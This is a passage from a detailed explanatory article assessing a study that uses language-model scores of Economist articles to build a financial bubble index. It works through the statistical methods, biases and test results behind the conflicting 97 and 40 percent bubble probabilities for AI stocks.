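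The press accounts of the index don't mention any of these precautions. A fairly easy test would be to score a sample of articles twice, once as printed and once with names and dates removed, and compare the change in bubble months with the change in normal months. If scores fell by the same amount in both, hindsight would be a less likely explanation for the index's success. A large fall only in famous bubbles such as 1929 would suggest that hindsight had affected the scores.

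### Scanning errors, old words and a house view

Software had to convert the older printed pages into text before a language model could process them. This software confuses similar characters and sometimes joins neighboring columns, which can attach half of a market report to an article about the Corn Laws. A language model can usually correct "rnania" to "mania", but it cannot detect that a dividend of 3 percent was misread as 8 percent. That error could make a share price seem more or less reasonable than it was. Such errors are likely to be more common in the earliest decades, so the scores for the railway mania are probably less reliable than those for the dot-com boom.

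Changes in vocabulary are less of a problem for a language model than they were for researchers who counted words. A good model can interpret Victorian complaints of "overtrading" and references to a "stag", someone who applied for new shares to sell them immediately. Judging how alarmed a writer was is harder. Contemporaries may have read a Victorian editor's mention of "some want of prudence" among investors as a serious warning, while a model trained on modern financial journalism might rate it as mild.

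A slow change in tone distorts the results less if the researchers compare each reading with earlier ones from the same source. Wilkins quotes the researchers as saying that a bubble becomes much more likely when the intensity of reporting "rises well above its own history". If every article from the 1850s scores a point too low, a sudden rise within that decade will still be visible, but comparing the 1850s directly with the 1990s would be less reliable.

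The scores also reflect the opinions of a small group of editors in London. In April 1998 *The Economist* ran a cover story on "America's bubble economy", almost two years before the Nasdaq peaked, and in June 2005 it wrote that the worldwide rise in house prices looked like the biggest bubble in history. Editors tend to return to a position once they have taken it, and their writers may mention it in articles on other subjects. Twenty articles expressing worry in a month may therefore represent one opinion. If so, the errors in their scores are not independent, and averaging would reduce them less than the calculation above suggests.

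Scores for foreign markets depend on what *The Economist*'s editors noticed and chose to print. In the nineteenth century, a boom in London shares could fill several pages a week, while an equally extreme boom abroad might get a paragraph if British investors had no money in it. A low score for a foreign market could mean that prices there were reasonable, or only that *The Economist* printed little about it.

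## Turning the scores into a bubble probability

Scoring the articles gave Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Yannelis several monthly series, such as one for excessive speculation and one for regulatory warnings. To turn these into a single probability, they had to decide how much weight to give each series and how high the combined reading must be before a bubble becomes likely. They used three models, which gave very different probabilities for September 2026.

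Sputnik identifies the model that gave 97 percent as a dynamic factor model, a statistical method that extracts one hidden, slowly changing quantity from many series that move together. The coverage doesn't name the two models that gave about 40 percent. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) calls them "alternative statistical methods", which could mean anything from a simple average to a regression. The coverage doesn't give equations for any of the three, but the standard form of a dynamic factor model shows how such models work and where they can go wrong.

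### A hidden level of speculation

Economists often use dynamic factor models to track the business cycle. Employment, factory output and retail sales tend to rise and fall together, so economists model them as driven by a hidden factor, the general state of the economy, which nobody can measure directly. The bubble index uses the monthly scores instead, and its hidden factor should be something like the amount of speculation that *The Economist*'s writers were describing.

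Researchers usually begin by rescaling each score so that its historical average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A score of 2 then means two standard deviations above that score's own average. The model assumes that each score is partly the hidden factor and partly noise:

x(i,t) = λ(i) × f(t) + e(i,t)

Here x(i,t) is score i in month t, f(t) is the factor in that month, and e(i,t) is the noise, meaning anything that moved only this score. The loading, λ(i), measures how closely the score follows the factor. If the loading is 0.9, the score rises by 0.9 on average when the factor rises by 1.

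Rescaling also removes some of what the team calls "crying wolf", the press's habit of warning of crashes far more often than they occur. If journalists always exaggerate by the same amount, the researchers remove that exaggeration when they subtract the average. The rescaled score then measures whether journalists "are warning louder than usual", as Grotteria put it in a statement that Wilkins quotes.

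The model is "dynamic" because the factor also depends on its own previous value:

f(t) = φ × f(t−1) + u(t)

φ measures persistence, and u(t) is whatever is new this month. If φ is 0.9 and the factor was 2 last month, the model forecasts 1.8 for this month before using this month's articles.

### Estimating something nobody can observe

Researchers can use the correlations between scores to estimate how closely each score follows the unobserved factor. If the noise in different scores is unrelated, two scores can be correlated only because both follow the factor. The factor has no natural units, so researchers set its standard deviation to 1. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their loadings.

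Suppose the scores for excessive speculation and investor mania have a correlation of 0.81, and each has a correlation of 0.54 with the score for valuation worries. Multiplying the two correlations that involve speculation and dividing by the third gives 0.81 × 0.54 ÷ 0.54, or 0.81. This is the square of speculation's loading, so its loading is 0.9. The same method gives loadings of 0.9 for mania and 0.6 for valuation worries.

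Real data never fit this neatly, and with more scores, different combinations of them give different answers. A computer therefore searches for the loadings, noise levels and persistence that make the observed scores most probable. One common method starts with guessed loadings, uses them to estimate the factor in every month, uses those estimates to improve the loadings, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

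Scores that move together get more weight because they contain less noise. Each rescaled score has a variance of 1, and the factor accounts for a part equal to the square of the loading. The rest is noise, with a variance of 0.19 for a loading of 0.9 and 0.91 for a loading of 0.3. If the factor and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate of the factor weights each score by its loading divided by the variance of its noise. The weight is 4.7 for the score with the higher loading and 0.33 for the other, so the first counts about 14 times as much.

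This rule works well only if the noise in each score is unrelated to the noise in the others, which is doubtful here. A language model produced all the scores from the same articles, and "excessive speculation" and "investor mania" are nearly the same thing. If the language model overrates the speculation in an article, it will probably overrate the mania too. The standard dynamic factor model would treat that shared error as two independent pieces of evidence, making its estimate too certain. More elaborate versions allow for related noise, but the coverage doesn't mention whether the team used one.

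The method also finds the factor without using any information about past bubbles. The factor is whatever the scores have most in common, which may be speculation but could also be the editors' general pessimism. Suppose regulators gave warnings only before the worst crashes, while the other scores rose and fell with every boom. The score for regulators' warnings would be the most useful, but the method would give it a low weight because it seldom moved with the others.

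### The effect of earlier months

Each month, a procedure called the Kalman filter forecasts the factor from the previous month's estimate, compares the forecast with the new scores, and moves the estimate part of the way toward them. It moves the estimate less when the scores are noisier.

Suppose there is only one score, which equals the factor plus noise that varies as much as the factor, and that persistence is 0.9. The filter eventually moves the estimate about 30 percent of the way from the forecast to the new score each month. If the score jumps from 0 to 2 for one month, the estimate rises to 0.6 and then fades. If the score stays at 2, the estimate reaches 1.2 after three months and eventually levels off at about 1.6. If the score then drops to 0 for a month, the estimate falls to about 1.0.

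A long run of articles expressing worry can therefore keep the reading high after the worry has faded. A model that used only the current month's scores would react faster to both real changes and false alarms. The two models could easily give different readings for September 2026 even if they weighted the scores identically.

Researchers studying the past can also use a smoother, which revises each month's estimate using data from later months. According to Sputnik, the dynamic factor model gave 92 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. If the team used a smoother, that figure partly reflects articles published after the peak, when prices were already falling. The last month in a series has no later data to revise its estimate, so the 92 and 97 percent wouldn't be fully comparable. Even without a smoother, the figure for 2000 probably involves some hindsight, because researchers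 normally estimate the loadings from the whole period.

### From a factor to a percentage

A factor of 2.8 is not a probability. The usual way to convert it is to take past months that historians have labeled as bubble or normal and fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 100 percent:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × f))

The number *e* is about 2.718, *a* sets the probability when the factor is at its average of 0, and *b* sets how steeply the probability rises. A computer finds the *a* and *b* that make the historians' labels most probable, so that bubble months get high probabilities and other months get low ones. The team had labels, since they compared the index with 22 known bubbles, but the coverage doesn't confirm that they converted the factor this way.

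The curve is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the probability of a bubble divided by the probability of no bubble. Every increase of 1 in the factor multiplies the odds by the same amount, e^b. The table uses invented values of −3.5 for a and 2 for b, so each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

| Factor, in standard deviations above average | Odds of a bubble | Probability |
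|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 33 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 to 4.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 4 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

If the factor follows a bell curve, these values give an average probability of about 10 percent over all months. A change in the factor affects the probability most in the middle of its range, where going from 1 to 2 adds 44 percentage points. Going from 3 to 4 adds only 7 points, though both changes multiply the odds by the same amount.

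### The same articles, two probabilities

The choice of weights alone can produce very different probabilities. Suppose that in one month the articles are full of speculation and mania, but their writers express only the usual worry about valuations, and regulators are quieter than normal. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores earlier months for simplicity.

| Score | This month | Loading | Equal weight | Factor weight |
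|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive speculation | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.465 |
| Investor mania | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.465 |
| Valuation worries | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.092 |
| Regulatory warnings | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.032 |

With equal weights, the combined reading is (3.0 + 2.8 + 0 − 1.2) ÷ 4, or 1.15. With factor weights it is 2.66, because the two high scores get almost all the weight.

These readings aren't directly comparable, because an average of four partly unrelated scores normally varies less than the factor estimate. With these loadings, the standard deviation is 0.76 for the equal-weight average and 0.95 for the factor estimate. Dividing each reading by its standard deviation gives 1.5 for the average and 2.8 for the factor estimate. On the curve from the previous table, 1.5 corresponds to a 38 percent probability of a bubble and 2.8 to 89 percent.

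Factor weights can also give a lower probability than equal weights. If valuation worries scored 3.0, regulatory warnings 2.8, speculation 0 and mania −1.2, the equal-weight probability would still be 38 percent, but the factor weights would give 2 percent. Two researchers who agreed on the score of every article could therefore get very different bubble probabilities by choosing different weights.

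In practice, researchers would fit a separate curve to each combined reading, and the reading that had more clearly separated past bubbles from normal months would get the steeper curve. This could widen or narrow the gap.

### How far apart 97 and 40 percent are

The dynamic factor model's probability of 97 percent means odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of a bubble, while the 40 percent from the other two models means odds of 2 to 3. The first odds are about 48 times as high as the second. Rounding affects this ratio a lot because 97 percent is so close to certainty. The ratio would be about 41 if the dynamic factor model's unrounded figure were 96.5 percent and about 58 if it were 97.5 percent.

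The gap also reflects a disagreement about how strong the evidence is. If the base rate is 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9), the month's articles must be 6 times as likely to appear in a bubble month as in a normal one to raise the probability to 40 percent, and about 290 times as likely to raise it to 97 percent. A ratio of 6 is believable for a magazine whose writers often worry about markets, but a ratio of 290 requires coverage that almost never appears in normal times.

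In the invented example, different weights multiplied the odds by about 13. Weights could therefore explain much of a 48-fold gap, but the rest would probably have to come from how the models treat earlier months or from a steeper curve. Without the names of the other two models, it isn't possible to tell how much each cause contributed to the real gap.

### What the probability refers to

A logistic curve fitted to historians' labels estimates how often historians have labeled months with similar readings as bubbles. The 97 percent for September 2026 would therefore be the chance that historians will eventually label that month a bubble, assuming that they and *The Economist* behave as they did in the past. It doesn't directly estimate whether AI stocks cost more than their future earnings justify.

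Historians mostly apply the label "bubble" after prices have collapsed, so the probability from a model trained on such labels partly reflects the chance of an eventual crash. It doesn't forecast that a crash is imminent.

Labels also need start and end dates. A historian could reasonably begin the dot-com bubble in 1995, when the first big internet company sold shares to the public, or in late 1998, when prices began their steepest climb. Choosing 1995 adds more than three years of milder coverage to the bubble period, which would flatten the fitted curve and raise the probability at low readings.

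Labels from a statistical test, like the ones Atsiwo used, avoid the dispute over dates. But such a test labels any sufficiently explosive rise in prices as a bubble, even one that later earnings justify, so the result would be the probability of an explosive rise rather than of a bubble.

The base rate also depends on how the researchers count months. If each of the 22 bubbles lasted two years, there were 528 bubble months. The articles cover about 2,040 months, so if no two bubbles overlapped, about 26 percent of months had a bubble somewhere. If the researchers counted each of the ten countries separately, there would be about 20,400 country-months, and the base rate would be 2.6 percent. Evidence that gives a 40 percent bubble probability with the lower base rate gives about 90 percent with the higher one.

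### Readings above anything in the past

A logistic curve fitted to past months gives a probability for any reading, however extreme, and that probability approaches 100 percent as the reading rises. If the highest reading in the labeled data was 3, the data contain no direct evidence about a reading of 4. The table's 99 percent for a reading of 4 comes from the assumption that the odds keep multiplying by 7.4.

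Not all methods make this assumption. A researcher could group past months by score and calculate the share of each group that belonged to a bubble. If 40 percent of the months in the highest group did, this method would give 40 percent for any reading above that group's lower limit, no matter how far above. Methods based on decision trees have a similar ceiling. If either of the unnamed models works this way, its 40 percent could reflect how few extreme months there have been rather than reassuring evidence about AI stocks.

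The 97 percent may depend on this kind of extrapolation, since it is higher than the same model's reading at the dot-com peak. The best check is calibration, which means that roughly 97 in 100 of the months the model put at about 97 percent should have been bubble months. Nobody can do this check if few or no earlier months had readings that high. Even a dozen such months would be weak evidence if they all came from the same bubble.

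On the invented curve, a rise of just half a standard deviation in the factor also lifts the probability from 92 to 97 percent. The articles end in 2013, but Sputnik reports that the team extended the index to September 2026. The coverage doesn't explain what they used for the later years. If they used a new source with a slightly more anxious tone, the probability could rise that much without any change in the market.

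Testing whether the index ranks months correctly can't show whether 97 or 40 percent is closer to the true probability. According to Techkoll, the index's pairwise ranking score was 74 percent overall and 94 percent for the dot-com bubble. Dividing all the index's probabilities by ten would leave both scores unchanged, because the months would stay in the same order. Wilkins mistakenly presents the 94 percent as the probability the index gave before the dot-com crash.

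The 74 percent ranking score gives a rough idea of how extreme a reading must be to justify a 97 percent bubble probability. If readings in bubble months and normal months follow bell curves of equal width, that score means the average bubble month is only 0.9 standard deviations above the average normal month. With a base rate of 10 percent, a reading would have to be 2.4 standard deviations above the average for normal months to justify a 40 percent probability, and 6.7 to justify 97 percent. Readings that high practically never occur on a bell curve.

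That calculation may underrate the dynamic factor model. The coverage doesn't specify which model the 74 percent refers to. The index also evidently detected some bubbles much better than others, so its readings probably vary more in bubble months than in normal ones. If they vary twice as much, a reading of about 3.8 would be enough for 97 percent. That is still very high, and until the team shows that the September reading was that unusual, 40 percent is easier to defend.

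### Averaging the three models

If the probabilities of 97, 40 and 40 percent were combined into one headline figure, the choice of average would decide whether it was above or below one half. The simple average is 59 percent and the median is 40 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is also a standard method, gives 71 percent.

An average of forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This works best when the forecasters use different information. All three models apparently use scores from the same articles, so their errors are probably similar. If look-ahead bias raised the scores of articles from famous bubbles, all three would have learned from the same inflated scores, and averaging wouldn't remove the bias.

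Weighting the models equally would also be hard to justify. The two that gave about 40 percent may be minor variations on one method, in which case together they should get little more weight than a single model. Using only the 97 percent figure because it comes from the most sophisticated model would be no better, since complicated models can fit the peculiarities of a few past bubbles.

A fairer way to set the weights would be to leave out one bubble and some normal months at a time, fit all three models to the rest, and score the bubble probabilities they give for the omitted periods. The scoring should penalize confident mistakes heavily. If the dynamic factor model regularly gave high probabilities to the omitted bubbles and low ones to the normal months, it would get most of the weight. With only 22 bubbles, though, one or two lucky results could decide which model scored best.

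## Testing the index on 22 past bubbles

Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Yannelis tested the index on 22 bubbles in ten countries. According to Techkoll, these include the railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. If the index works, its readings should be higher while one of these bubbles was growing than at other times.

### The list of bubbles

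It's unclear from the coverage who drew up the list or how they decided when each bubble began and ended. *Boom and Bust* (2020), a history of bubbles by William Quinn and John Turner, who helped build the *Times* index, has chapters covering only about eight bubbles between 1843 and 2013. To reach 22, Grotteria and colleagues must have used a looser definition or counted some international booms once for each country.

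Counting bubbles by country would make the test look bigger than it is. House prices soared in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Spain in the early 2000s, which could count as four bubbles. But *The Economist* was warning about house prices around the world in 2005, so one series of articles could produce four successes for the index.

Wilkins quotes the team as writing that the index picks out "many historical bubble episodes", including the dot-com boom, the rise in house prices before 2008 and the savings and loan crisis. "Many" implies that the index missed others, but the coverage doesn't name them. All three examples are American and come from the last few decades of the archive, where the printed text is cleanest and look-ahead bias could be strongest. The team may have left the railway mania out of its examples because the index missed it, or only because modern readers know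 the others better.

The savings and loan crisis is an odd choice for a list of bubbles, because economists usually call it a banking crisis. Savings and loans were American mortgage lenders, and about a thousand of them failed between 1986 and 1995, many after lending heavily to property developers. A high reading was a real warning if the team's dates cover the property boom that came before the failures. If the dates cover the failures themselves, a high reading was much easier to get, since journalists were by then regularly reporting on collapsed lenders.

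### What the 74 percent measures

The main result is the pairwise ranking score, the share of pairs of one bubble month and one normal month in which the bubble month has the higher reading. For example, suppose three bubble months have readings of 35, 22 and 12, and four normal months have readings of 25, 15, 10 and 8. The 35 exceeds all four normal readings, the 22 exceeds three and the 12 exceeds two. The bubble month is higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the score is 75 percent. The actual index scored 74 percent across the 22 bubbles and 94 percent for the dot-com bubble.

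Both numbers have confused journalists. The 94 percent describes how often dot-com months ranked above normal ones, but the Wilkins article treated it as a probability. 24 Канал's *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on that article, repeated the mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the dynamic factor model did give a probability of 92 percent at the peak in 2000.

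中财网 misread the 74 percent as the share of bubble periods in which the index picked up the signal. That share depends on how high a reading must be to count as a signal. In the small example, the ranking score is 75 percent whether the alarm is set at 30 or 11. An alarm set at 30 catches one of the three bubble months and raises no false alarms, while one set at 11 catches all three but also goes off in two normal months.

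An average of 74 percent could also come from very different sets of scores. The index might have scored 74 percent on every bubble or, if each bubble counts equally, 94 percent on 11 of them and 54 percent, little better than a coin toss, on the other 11. A table with a separate score for each of the 22 bubbles would show investors how much the results varied and whether the index did well on booms in technology shares.

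The dot-com score does give some information about timing. Suppose the team dated that bubble to the 24 months before the peak. If the index was at first no better than chance and then higher than in every normal month, that first period could have lasted only about three months, because (3 × 50 + 21 × 100) ÷ 24 is about 94. So the index must have been high almost from the team's start date for the bubble. That would be impressive if the start date was in 1995, but much less so if it was in late 1998.

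Вильтовский reports in *Учёные подсчитали, насколько близко рынок ИИ подошёл к краху* that the method detected abnormal overheating in dot-com shares in March 2000. The Nasdaq peaked that same month, so this reading alone would have been a very late warning.

The result also depends on which normal months are used for comparison. *The Economist* may have written more about speculation in the 1990s than in the 1860s. If so, a month in 1999 would outrank most Victorian months even if the magazine's writers were no more worried than in 1993. Comparing 1999 only with normal months from the previous 15 years or so would be a harder and fairer test. The coverage doesn't indicate whether the team tried this.

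The 74 percent rests on less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. If each bubble lasted two years, the bubble months and normal months could be paired in roughly 800,000 ways. But months within one bubble resemble each other, so treating each bubble as a single result is safer. If scores for individual bubbles typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points, the average of 22 would be uncertain by about 20 ÷ √22, or 4 points. The plausible range would then be about 66 to 82 percent. If the list contains only a dozen separate episodes, the range widens to about 62 to 86 percent.

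Even the low end of the wider range is above 50 percent, so unless hindsight produced the result, *The Economist*'s articles contained some information about bubbles.

### Why a good ranking still produces false alarms

Anyone who wants to act on the index has to choose a reading that counts as an alarm. If 100 out of 1,000 months belonged to bubbles, an alarm that caught 60 percent of the bubble months but also went off in 25 percent of the normal ones would be right 60 times and wrong 225 times. Only about 21 percent of its 285 alarms would be real.

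Those rates are invented, but they fit the published result. If readings in bubble months and normal months follow bell curves of equal width, an index with that alarm has a ranking score of 74 percent. The same assumption lets us calculate what happens when the alarm is set higher or lower.

| Normal months wrongly flagged | Bubble months caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 normal months | Share of alarms that are real |
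|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82 | 450 | 15% |
| 25% | 60 | 225 | 21% |
| 10% | 36 | 90 | 29% |
| 5% | 24 | 45 | 35% |
| 1% | 8 | 9 | 47% |

Raising the alarm threshold makes each warning more likely to be right, but the index then misses most bubbles. Even at the strictest threshold in the table, slightly more than half of the warnings are wrong, and the index misses 92 of the 100 bubble months.

The results would be much better if every bubble were as easy to detect as the dot-com one. With a ranking score of 94 percent, an alarm that flagged 5 percent of normal months would catch 71 of the 100 bubble months, and 61 percent of its alarms would be correct.

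The base rate matters just as much. The earlier estimates of it for the 22 bubbles ranged from 2.6 percent of months, counting each country separately, to 26 percent, counting a bubble anywhere in the world. The alarm in the example, which is right 21 percent of the time, would be right 6 percent of the time at the lower rate and 46 percent at the higher one. But at the higher rate it would only signal a bubble somewhere in the world, which is not much help in deciding whether to sell American shares.

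An alarm that is right 21 percent of the time can still be useful, because the chance of a bubble was only 10 percent before it went off. A bank regulator could reasonably respond by asking lenders to hold a little more capital, which does limited harm if there is no bubble. An investor who sold everything at each alarm would sell needlessly about four times in five.

### Crying wolf

The team also compared the press's warnings with what happened next. According to Sputnik, the articles implied an average crash probability of 20 percent, but a major crash followed within six months only 5.7 percent of the time, so the implied probability was about 3.5 times too high. "The press cries wolf all the time," Grotteria said in the statement Wilkins quotes, but he added that the wolf does sometimes come.

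A source that always exaggerates by the same factor can still be useful. If an editor multiplies every risk by 3.5, a month with a true crash risk of 4 percent will sound like 14 percent, and one with a true risk of 8 percent will sound like 28 percent. Readers who take the editor literally will overestimate the risk in both months, but they will be right that the second is twice as risky. The exaggeration doesn't change the order of the months, so it doesn't affect the ranking score. Anyone who knows the factor can divide by it to recover the true risk.

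Real exaggeration is unlikely to be this regular. It can't be a fixed number of percentage points, because subtracting the average excess of 14.3 points from the lowest monthly figure, 12 percent, would give a negative probability. It could be a constant factor, but then an implied crash risk of 40 percent would mean a true risk of only about 11 percent, and a crash usually wouldn't follow even a very strong warning.

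Ordinary investors exaggerate the risk of a crash about as much as journalists do. Since 1989 Robert Shiller has asked American investors how likely they think a crash like those of October 1929 or October 1987 is in the next six months. In *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016), William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Shiller reported an average answer of about 19 percent, while market history suggested a probability below 2 percent. The investors' average is close to the press's 20 percent. However, Shiller's question is about a severe fall in a single day, which is rarer than the crashes in the new study.

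If the team asked a language model to turn each article into a crash probability, part of the exaggeration in the 20 percent figure could come from the model rather than the journalists. Models, like people answering surveys, may tend to avoid answers as low as 1 or 2 percent, which would help explain why the monthly average never fell below 12. The team could check this by giving the model dull articles about cotton prices or shipping rates. If it still answered 12 percent, that would suggest the model accounts for some of the exaggeration.

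Exaggeration does the most damage when it changes over time, and the investor surveys suggest that it may. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller found that investors thought a crash more likely when the market had recently fallen, when the press had given prominence to bad market news, and even when an earthquake had recently struck nearby. If journalists react in the same way, they will warn most strongly just after prices have dropped, when much of the danger may have passed.

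The Office of Financial Research's *Economic Narratives Shape How Investors Perceive Risks* (2023) notes that historical comparisons often appear in the news when large shocks hit financial markets. After a 15 percent fall, for example, articles may begin to mention 1929. If the team's dates for a bubble run past the peak, these articles would raise the index in months labeled as bubble months, and the test would count that as a success even though the crash had already started. Scoring only the months before each peak would remove the problem.

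The press can also affect the market it describes. *Crash Narratives* (Kim, Goetzmann and Shiller, 2023) found that investors surveyed the day after the press ran stories about past crashes gave higher crash probabilities. Internet searches about stock market crashes were also more common when the press used these stories, and the stories helped predict market volatility. So the articles that raise the index could also help cause the nervous trading that follows. However, the survey effect appeared within a day, and it is not evidence that a few alarming articles could push share prices down for a year or two.

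### The claim that crashes always followed

Sputnik also reports that a crash followed every time the index rose above 40 to 50 percent. It is easy to find a threshold with a perfect record after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence that the index is more reliable than the table of false alarms suggests. In the example with seven months, the highest reading was 35 and came from a bubble month, so every reading above 30 was correct. Any index, however poor, has such a threshold if its highest reading came before a crash. The record would be much stronger evidence if the team had fixed the threshold before looking at the results, and a range as loose as "40 to 50" suggests that they may not have.

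A time limit is also essential, since every stock market crashes eventually. The 5.7 percent figure implies that about 116 of the archive's 2,040 months were followed by a crash within six months. Each crash accounts for about six of those months, so there were roughly 19 crashes, or one every nine years. If crashes came at random, the chance of at least one after any given month would be about 20 percent within two years and about 68 percent within ten.

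Sputnik doesn't report how many times the index crossed the threshold or how soon a crash had to follow. If the index crossed it in five separate episodes and a crash followed within two years each time, the odds against this happening by luck would be about 3,000 to 1. With a ten-year limit, luck would produce the same record about one time in seven.

Even five correct alarms out of five would leave a lot of doubt about the next one, because a signal that is right only 55 percent of the time gets five in a row about once in 20 tries. The episodes also have to be separate, so thirty high readings in a row during the late 1990s followed by one crash count as a single success.

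### Returns on the Nasdaq

According to Techkoll, high readings have historically come before lower returns on the Nasdaq over the next 12 to 24 months. This claim specifies a time frame, but it covers a much shorter history because the Nasdaq Composite dates only from 1971 and overlaps with the archive for less than 43 years. That gives 21 separate two-year periods, or 27 if the test runs to 2026. A researcher who calculates a new two-year return every month gets hundreds of observations, but each shares 23 of its 24 months with the next.

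The Nasdaq's 78 percent fall between March 2000 and October 2002 probably dominates the result, because it was far larger than any other since 1971. Suppose the index was high in three periods, and the Nasdaq returned 10, 5 and −60 percent in the year after each. The average return is −15 percent, which makes a high index look like a strong warning, but without the last period the average is 7.5 percent. The simplest check is to repeat the test without the years around 2000.

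The return claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the index gave an early warning of the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq rose from about 1,870 at the end of April 1998, the month of *The Economist*'s cover story on America's bubble economy, to about 3,860 two years later, even though the crash had begun by then. If the index was already high in 1998, those readings came before some of the best returns in the Nasdaq's history. Both claims can be true only if the index rose well above its 1998 level in late 1999 and 2000. The ranking score can't show whether it did, because it compares bubble months only with normal months.

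中财网 reports that the index reduced the error in forecasting the Nasdaq's 12-month return by 11 percent. If a forecast is typically wrong by 25 percentage points, that would reduce the error to about 22 points. If the 11 percent refers to squared error, which researchers often report, the typical error would fall only to about 23.6 points. An investor would hardly notice either improvement in a single year, but either would be a big success in research on stock returns, where very few measures improve forecasts at all.

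That success would depend on the forecasts using only information available at the time. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal showed in 2008 that most well-known predictors of stock returns, such as dividend yields, worked well when researchers fitted them to the whole of history but would have been of little use to an investor at the time. It isn't clear from coverage of the bubble index whether the team tested it using only the information available before each bubble or fitted it to the whole of history.

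To test the index properly on the dot-com bubble, the researchers would have to set the weights, the threshold and the definition of a high reading using only articles and bubbles from before 1995, and then calculate the index month by month through 2002 without changing anything. The article scores could still have look-ahead bias.

In earlier research, periods of heavy speculation on the *Times* index were followed by higher returns on British shares over the next five years. This doesn't contradict the Nasdaq result, because the horizon, market and method are all different. But it shows that more talk of speculation doesn't always mean lower returns.

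### Most articles about doomed shares don't mention a bubble

Robin Greenwood, who led the study of industry booms, has also studied what people believe about individual companies during a boom. He and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School identified 5,306 episodes between 1980 and 2023 in which an American company's share price soared and then collapsed. Their results seem to suggest that an index built on press warnings has little chance of working. *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of the articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that the proportion didn't rise once the crash had begun.

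For a share to be included, its price had to have at least doubled over the previous year, still be rising, and be more than five times the company's sales or book value per share. The price then had to fall by at least 50 percent within 24 months. Klement adds in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* that the price had to have doubled within the last six months.

Professional investors did no better than journalists. When prices peaked, stock analysts expected these shares to return 52 percent over the next year, compared with 35 percent for the average share, and only 7 percent of their forecasts were negative. Few investors were betting on a fall, partly because it was expensive to borrow the shares to do so.

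Greenwood and Stolborg's finding is compatible with the index's success, because even a low share of articles mentioning a bubble can be a strong signal. Suppose 8 percent of articles mention a bubble during one and 2 percent do at other times. A single article is then almost useless, because it probably won't mention a bubble in either case. But out of 100 articles a month, about 8 would mention one during a bubble and about 2 at other times. An alarm set to go off at six mentions would do so in 82 percent of bubble months and fewer than 2 percent of normal ones. Real counts would be less reliable because journalists copy each other, but counting mentions across many articles would still give a stronger signal than reading one.

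The actual share of just under 10 percent can therefore be judged high or low only against the share for ordinary companies, which neither Powell nor Klement gives. As a very rough comparison, about one in 370 business articles in *The Times* over its whole history contained the word "bubble". Even a 5 percent share would be about 18 times as high, but the word has become more common since the 1990s, and Greenwood and Stolborg also counted other words.

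The two studies also examined different episodes and sources. Many of the 5,306 episodes must involve small companies that no historian would list as bubbles, and an article about such a company is more likely to cover its latest earnings than the state of the market. *The Economist* devotes much more of its space to whole markets, and its writers give opinions. The index also doesn't depend on particular words, so it can pick up articles that describe a bubble without naming it.

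Greenwood and Stolborg's evidence on timing is harder to reconcile with the index. According to Klement, talk of a bubble in Yahoo picked up about a year before its shares peaked at the start of 2000, but once the bubble had burst, the share of articles that mentioned one was only about half what it had been in 1997 and 1998. Powell is more pessimistic about the same case and finds little evidence that the press recognized the bubble while it was forming. In either account, the warnings were not most frequent when they would have been most useful. If writers get tired of repeating a warning after being wrong for two years, an index of their warnings could fall just as a bubble becomes most dangerous.

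That doesn't seem to have happened to the index in 2000, when the dynamic factor model gave 92 percent at the peak. *The Economist* had been skeptical of American share prices for years and kept saying so. This may make it a better source than the average newspaper, but the dot-com result also depends partly on the persistence of one group of editors, whose successors might give up sooner.

Powell and Klement both conclude that widespread talk of a bubble is no reason to expect a crash soon, and Powell even calls it reassuring. Greenwood and Stolborg's figures on the press can't support Powell's claim, because they cover only shares that went on to crash. Supporting it would require evidence that shares with few warnings crashed more often than equally expensive shares with many.

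Greenwood and Stolborg made this kind of comparison for analysts. Among shares that had soared, a one-standard-deviation increase in analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth raised the probability of a 50 percent crash from 67 to 75 percent. But analysts can be extremely optimistic about a company in the same month that *The Economist* is warning about the whole market, as many analysts were in 1999.

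## The reading for September 2026 and its release in November

The 796,000 articles behind the index end in 2013, but the reading that made the news was for September 2026. To produce it, Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Yannelis had to extend their series by almost 13 years, and it isn't clear from the coverage how they did so.

Sputnik writes that the team extrapolated the index to September 2026, but Sputnik's Afghan service says the team examined market data up to that month. These could be very different calculations, and the meaning of the 97 percent depends on which one the team used.

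### Getting from 2013 to 2026

Extrapolating the index from December 2013 without any new information couldn't have produced 97 percent. If the hidden factor has a persistence of 0.9, only about a ten-millionth of its starting value is left after 153 months, so the forecast is the historical average, which is 3 percent on the invented curve used earlier. Even with a persistence of 0.99 and a starting value as extreme as 3, the forecast would be only about 10 percent.

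The team must therefore have used newer data, most likely the articles that *The Economist* has published since 2013. They could have run the same filter and scoring instructions on those articles, calculated monthly scores, and put these into the three models without changing the weights. At the archive's average of 390 articles a month, that is about 60,000 more articles, which would cost about $60 to process once at the price assumed earlier.

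In the statement that Wilkins quotes, Grotteria said that what matters is whether journalists are warning louder than usual, and added, "Right now, they are." This suggests that the team did read recent journalism, because he could hardly know this from articles that end in 2013.

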